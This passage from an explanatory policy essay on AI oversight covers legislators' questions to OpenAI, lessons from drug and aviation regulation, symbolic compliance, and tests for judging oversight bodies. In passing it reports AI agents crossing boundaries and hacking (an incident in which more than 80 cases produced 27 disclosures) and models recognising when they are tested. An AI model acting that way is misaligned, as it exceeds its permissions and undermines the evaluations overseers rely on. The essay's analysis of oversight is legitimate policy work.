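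There is little evidence that any of this improves laws. In the most relevant experiment, Crowley and colleagues (2021) randomly chose some congressional offices to work with researchers on child and family policy. Members in those offices introduced about 23% more bills that referred to research than members in the comparison group. This shows that access to experts changes what legislators write, but not that the bills were better or that more of them passed. Nobody seems to have run a similar test with AI specialists.

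### Questions to OpenAI

On 10 August 2026, 29 members of the House of Representatives sent Sam Altman a letter with 23 numbered questions about the Hugging Face incident (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A few signers, such as the physicist Bill Foster, have scientific training, but most don't. The table paraphrases five of their questions.

| What the members asked | How useful the question is | Who can judge the answer |
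|---|---|---|
| When did OpenAI learn of the breach, and was that before or after Hugging Face detected it? | Very; Hugging Face's records can confirm the answer | Anyone |
| How often did agents inside the company cross a boundary in the past year, and how many cases did OpenAI disclose? | Very; it exposes a gap between events and reports | Anyone, once the terms are clear |
| How had OpenAI classified these models under its own framework, and were the required safeguards in place? | Very; it applies the company's own rules | A reader with AI literacy |
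| What does the models' written reasoning show about why they chose to hack? | Useful, but the reasoning may be incomplete | A specialist |
| Will you guarantee that this never happens again? | Hardly at all; nobody could honestly say yes | Nobody |

The second question was especially well chosen. The figures in California's lawsuit, more than 80 incidents compared with 27 disclosed, are close to an answer.

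The members' sharpest question also required careful reading rather than mathematics. In February 2026 OpenAI admitted that it lacked robust tests for long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work alone for long periods. The same month it released a model without certain safeguards because, it said, the model lacked long-range autonomy. The members asked what OpenAI would do to comply with its framework now that its models clearly had that ability. Someone had to know both documents well to notice the problem, and a good staff member or an advocacy group can do that for a legislator.

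The signers asked good questions, but they were in the House minority and couldn't issue a subpoena to compel answers. Mission Local reports that members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". One signer, Ro Khanna, had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and said he didn't regret it, because he wants federal regulation instead.

A week earlier, 15 state attorneys general had sent Altman a very different letter (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They listed 11 categories of material that OpenAI must preserve, warned of penalties in court if it didn't, and demanded protection for whistleblowers, but asked for few explanations. The letter took legal skill and almost no knowledge of AI to write, and it made later questions harder to evade.

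The same letter shows where technical knowledge would have helped. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could run them safely. If OpenAI had stopped these tests and kept releasing models, it would have known less about the risk to the public. An adviser with evaluative competence would probably have suggested also asking OpenAI to delay the releases.

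### The comparison with medicine and aviation

Legislators already govern medicine and aviation, though few of them are doctors or pilots. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Congress set the standard of proof and decided who had to meet it, but left statistical questions, such as how many patients a trial needs, to the Food and Drug Administration. This is a strong argument that members of Congress don't have to understand neural networks before they can regulate them.

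But the 1962 law relied on researchers who already knew how to run a controlled trial and an agency whose own scientists could read the results, and AI mostly lacks equivalents. Tests of AI models are much less settled, so a law that demanded "substantial evidence" of safety would leave a regulator to work out what that means. AI models, unlike drugs, also often change after approval.

Congress also learned about both industries from disasters. In 1938 it required companies to show that drugs were safe, after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It created the federal aviation agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128. If legislators wait for comparable evidence about AI, the first accident may be much larger. Near-miss reports would let them learn earlier, so the gap in SB 53 is serious.

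Legislators can misjudge a technical industry even when they have an experienced regulator to advise them. In October 2018 Congress passed an aviation law that encouraged the FAA to delegate more safety checks to manufacturers, as Boeing had wanted. The first 737 MAX crashed 24 days after the president signed it. The FAA had certified the aircraft the year before, so the law didn't cause the crash. But members had voted to expand a system that was already failing, and its weaknesses were not obvious from the text of the bill. Before voting on a clause like that, a committee can meet the agency's engineers without their managers or the industry present and ask what the clause would stop them from checking.

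## Checking whether oversight is real or symbolic

Oversight that changes nothing can look much like oversight that works, because both produce charters, committees, minutes and annual reports. Some symbolic oversight is deliberate, but sociologists and lawyers who have studied it think it often develops among people who mean well.

### How it happens without a plan

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why organisations in the same field look so similar on paper but work so differently in practice. They argued that organisations adopt the structures society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and money, whether or not they improve the work. If a structure gets in the way, managers keep it on paper and let staff work around it, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers keep inspection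 light. Outsiders such as boards of trustees and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value.

Meyer and Rowan expected more decoupling where results are hard to measure. They give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore their cure rates and define their job as treating patients. The safety of frontier AI is at least as hard to measure. Meyer and Rowan also mention a university that gains prestige and research grants by hiring a Nobel Prize winner, though its teaching may get no better. An AI developer can gain prestige in the same way by appointing an eminent trustee, even if the trustee never has time to read a test result.

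Meyer and Rowan illustrated their theory with examples but did not test it, and they did not condemn what they described. They thought displays of confidence could be sincere, and that people who commit to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

Vague laws give organisations more room to decide what compliance means. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. In a 1992 article, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, the sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers therefore had to work out what discrimination meant and how to measure their own compliance. A follow-up, *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999), traced how personnel professionals promoted internal grievance procedures, employers adopted them partly to symbolise compliance, and courts then adjusted their idea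 of fairness to include them.

Something similar may be starting in California, where SB 53 makes developers follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. Not For Private Gain reports that in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The coalition calls it a watered-down version of the earlier Preparedness Framework, which commits OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it reaches a critical capability and to work with third parties on evaluations. The newer document omits the first commitment and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from others. Breaking the newer document can bring penalties under SB 53, so the state enforces the weaker text, though a company has an ordinary reason to keep its legally binding promises narrow.

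Companies also have a financial reason to adopt the form of compliance. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) examined US laws that reduce a company's liability if it can show that it had an "effective" compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines of the time, a programme could count as effective even if it had failed to prevent the offence. That is fair to large companies, where somebody will eventually break a rule, but it leaves courts to judge a programme largely by features such as a written code, which a company that profits from misconduct can copy cheaply. Krawiec found little evidence that the programmes reduced misconduct. She did not accuse most managers of bad faith, and she noted that honest companies also have to buy these features to avoid harsh penalties.

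An audit may not reveal whether oversight is real or symbolic. In *The Audit Society* (1999, first published 1997), Power argued that the public and politicians had come to expect more from audits than auditors could deliver. Auditors often examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself, and the organisation then reshapes its work to make it easier to audit. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power listed his critics' main complaints, which were that he relied heavily on British examples, tended to choose cases where the problem had already appeared, and offered no theory of why it persists. His later model, in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), allows for auditing to add value too. His book is therefore better read as a warning about what can happen to AI audits than as a prediction.

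### What judges did when they could not see inside

Edelman and four colleagues tested part of this theory in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They analysed a random sample of 1,024 opinions by US federal judges in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly deferred to structures such as grievance procedures, and eventually inferred from their mere presence that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little power, and when the legal theory required a ruling on features of an organisation that were not directly observable.

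The study measured what judges wrote, so it can't show how many of these employers had discriminated. It also excluded disputes that settled early, because they produced no opinion. But judges deferred to visible structures most when they could not see the conduct they were supposed to judge, and a director who can't interpret a capability evaluation is in much the same position.

### Why a body that cannot judge substance checks procedure

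Suppose a committee's members have only AI literacy. They want to do their job but can't tell whether 300 trials were enough or whether the model recognised the test, so they check that the testers ran every test on the list, that the internal safety group signed the form and that the report arrived on time. A dangerous release can pass all of these checks. The company wrote the list and designed the form, so it has largely determined what the committee will find. After a few meetings, the company's staff know which questions to expect and put their effort into the documents that answer them.

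Nobody in this story has lied or skipped a step. One official review found that the aviation regulator had also followed its procedures on the 737 MAX.

Procedural checks, such as asking which tests ran without monitoring, are still useful when the overseers choose the questions themselves and take the answers from records that management can't rewrite.

More expertise helps overseers judge the substance of a safety report, but they also need time to review it. The staffing estimate for a regulator allowed six person-weeks to review one model's safety report, so a company with four major releases a year would need 24 weeks of specialist work. An expert director working one day a week would have about nine. The director could use that time well by focusing on the riskiest parts of each report, or could fall back on the same checklist as everyone else.

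Oversight can fail for lack of access or independence even when the people involved are technically competent. METR's evaluators understood Anthropic's evidence well, but readers outside the company could not see most of what had persuaded the evaluators. Ilya Sutskever knew more about OpenAI's models than any outside director, but he worked for the chief executive he was supposed to oversee.

### Six tests an outsider can apply

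An outsider can start with the oversight body's decisions, by asking for one case where management changed a plan after the body objected. The case should have a date and a description of the plan before and after. But a body that never refuses may still be a strong deterrent. Suppose a developer drops three of ten planned releases because it expects the body to refuse them. The record will show seven proposals and seven approvals, as it would for a rubber stamp. Only the company's earlier plans would reveal the difference. Frequent refusals can also mislead, if managers submit trivial proposals for the body to reject.

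An outsider should also ask what the body has learned without management's help, from employees, company records or an evaluator who reports to it directly. If members learned a specific fact before management mentioned it, that is good evidence of real oversight. Meetings with staff are weaker evidence if management chose the staff. Independent sources can still be inaccurate, since an employee may have a grudge and an outside evaluator may have relied on the company's own data.

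Total staff and hours are easy to count but can mislead. A large headcount may include people who also have other duties, and employees on loan from the developer add knowledge but little independence. It is more useful to know how many people work only for the oversight body, who can dismiss them, and how long members spent on a typical decision.

Written reasons show whether the members understood what they approved. An outsider who can see both texts should compare the body's reasons with management's proposal and check whether the reasons identify a weakness that management had not pointed out. Copied paragraphs are a bad sign, though members may sometimes agree with a good proposal and see no point in rewording it. Original prose is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can produce it in seconds. Answers a member gives in person, without notes, are harder to fake.

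The best evidence that an oversight body's formal powers are real is a decision that held even though executives, investors or staff fought it. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. A long period without conflict is ambiguous, and winning a minor dispute proves little. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept a shutdown test under independent observation, which can be done without waiting for a crisis. Such a test can confirm that the model shuts down when the committee orders it, but it can't show whether the committee would give that order the day before an expensive launch.

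Outsiders can use public reports to apply the other five tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each account to include a named decision owner, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. They prefer an honest "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. A report can meet these requirements and still mislead, because people who know which number outsiders will read can improve it without improving the work. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who lowers his patients' death rate by refusing the sickest ones. Some secrecy is also legitimate, for instance about a security flaw that the developer has not yet fixed.

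### Four bodies compared

The table applies the tests to two bodies inside companies and two in government, using what was public in early December 2026.

| Test | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision it changed | Yes, two formal delays; which models and why is not publicly known | Has chosen directors; any effect on a release is not publicly known | Has found flaws before release; any effect on a launch date is not publicly known | Not publicly known; its enforcement powers date from August |
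| Information obtained without management | Arranged, through Transluce's full findings; earlier sources not publicly known | Can request outside reviews; how often it has done so is not publicly known | Yes, from its own tests, but only if developers give it access | Can compel documents and access to models, but the companies supply them |
| Staff and hours of its own | No staff publicly known; hours not publicly known | Not publicly known | Yes, more than 100 technical staff | Yes, but its staff have many other duties |
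| Reasons in its own words | None published | None published about a release | Yes, in its research and test results | No decision on a frontier developer to explain yet |
| Power that survived resistance | Untested; the chair reports no pushback | Untested; no known removal of a director | No power to compel; lost access to new models for 17 days | Untested; a court challenge would be the first real test |
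| Public reporting | No regular report; the delays emerged at a trial | No known report on its own oversight | Yes, though not on how each developer responded | Confirms its requests to companies, but little about the replies |

Adding these answers into a score would be a mistake. The UK institute does well on four of the six tests but can't stop anything. The EU office can impose large fines, but it has had its powers for only four months, so its empty entries mean less than those of the trust, which is three years old, or the committee, which is two.

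"Not publicly known" is a different finding from "no", but outsiders don't have to treat it as neutral. They can assume the worst about what is missing, like the sceptical listener in the models of verifiable disclosure. That reasoning applies well to plain facts that would reveal no trade secrets, such as the number of staff who work for OpenAI's committee or the date when it first heard about the agents' message board. It applies less well to the reasons for a delay, because publishing them might reveal a dangerous ability or an unannounced product.

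### Scoring from outside: the OpenAI Report Card

The *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company on its duties under the law and its 2025 agreement with California's Attorney General. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. The report card also concludes that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from its mission statement and has since dismantled safety teams. It counts four dissolved in about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident.

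The authors are open critics of OpenAI. In May 2026 they wrote to the Attorney General that the company's board structure lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight, and they wrote in the card that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit. Graders who considered failure inevitable will probably read unclear evidence as failure. However, they credited OpenAI with meeting the formal requirement on directors, and they link most of their factual claims to documents readers can check.

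Those facts are more useful than the grades. Court documents from *Musk v. Altman*, for example, revealed a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement with California. Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo all personally held shares in Cerebras. D'Angelo sits on the safety committee, and a chip supplier tends to do better when its customers train and sell more models. Nothing suggests his shareholding affected his votes on safety, but none of the six tests would have uncovered it, so outsiders should also check members' investments.

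One weakness of the grades is that graders limited to public information end up judging structure, much as the judges in Edelman's research did. An outsider can count the directors who sit on both boards but can't see how they behave in meetings. A director on both boards may challenge management more than one who serves only the nonprofit. The card's criticism of the dissolved teams has a similar problem, because the staff may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company.

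### Whether weak oversight is worse than none

Krawiec's argument implies that symbolic oversight can do harm. If courts, customers and investors relax because a company has a compliance programme, the company faces less pressure to behave well than it would without one. The same could happen if legislators decided that frontier AI needed no regulator because each developer already had a safety committee.

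The opposing view is that strong oversight usually starts out weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older mechanisms of control, from football referees to stock-exchange trading halts, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision began as an agreement among banks, which statute later made binding. This evidence has the same flaw that critics found in Power's book. Mechanisms that stayed weak and disappeared are less likely to be on such a list, so the list can't show how often weak oversight becomes strong.

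Much of the disagreement is about what would happen without the weak body. In the earlier worked example, a body that trusted a poor evaluator had an average loss of 8.45 per model, compared with 10 from releasing everything and 4.5 from delaying everything. Such a body reduces the loss a little if the developer would otherwise release everything, but nearly doubles it if the public would otherwise insist on delay. With these invented numbers, the weak body does more harm than good if the chance that the public would insist on delay is above about 28%.

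For most frontier developers in 2023, the chance was probably well below that, since hardly any law required them to do anything. It is higher now that several states have passed laws, Congress is considering proposals, and OpenAI itself has asked California for stricter rules. A symbolic committee could therefore displace more real oversight today than it could three years ago.

The oversight bodies that grew stronger had help from outsiders who could see the bodies' weakness. Congress strengthened the US reactor safety committee, and two attorneys general strengthened OpenAI's safety committee. The reactor committee's written disagreement also gave Congress a reason to act. If a weak body's record shows only agreement, nobody has a reason to strengthen it.

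A new oversight body is therefore much more likely to be worth having if, from its first day, it may publish what it asked for and did not receive, and which decisions it had no time to examine. Its creators can also set a date, perhaps two years ahead, for someone outside the company to review its record and decide whether to give it more power or close it. Until then, courts and regulators should not give a developer credit merely for having the body. This would remove much of the financial reward for cosmetic compliance that worried Krawiec. A developer with an effective body could still earn credit by showing which of its decisions the body had changed.
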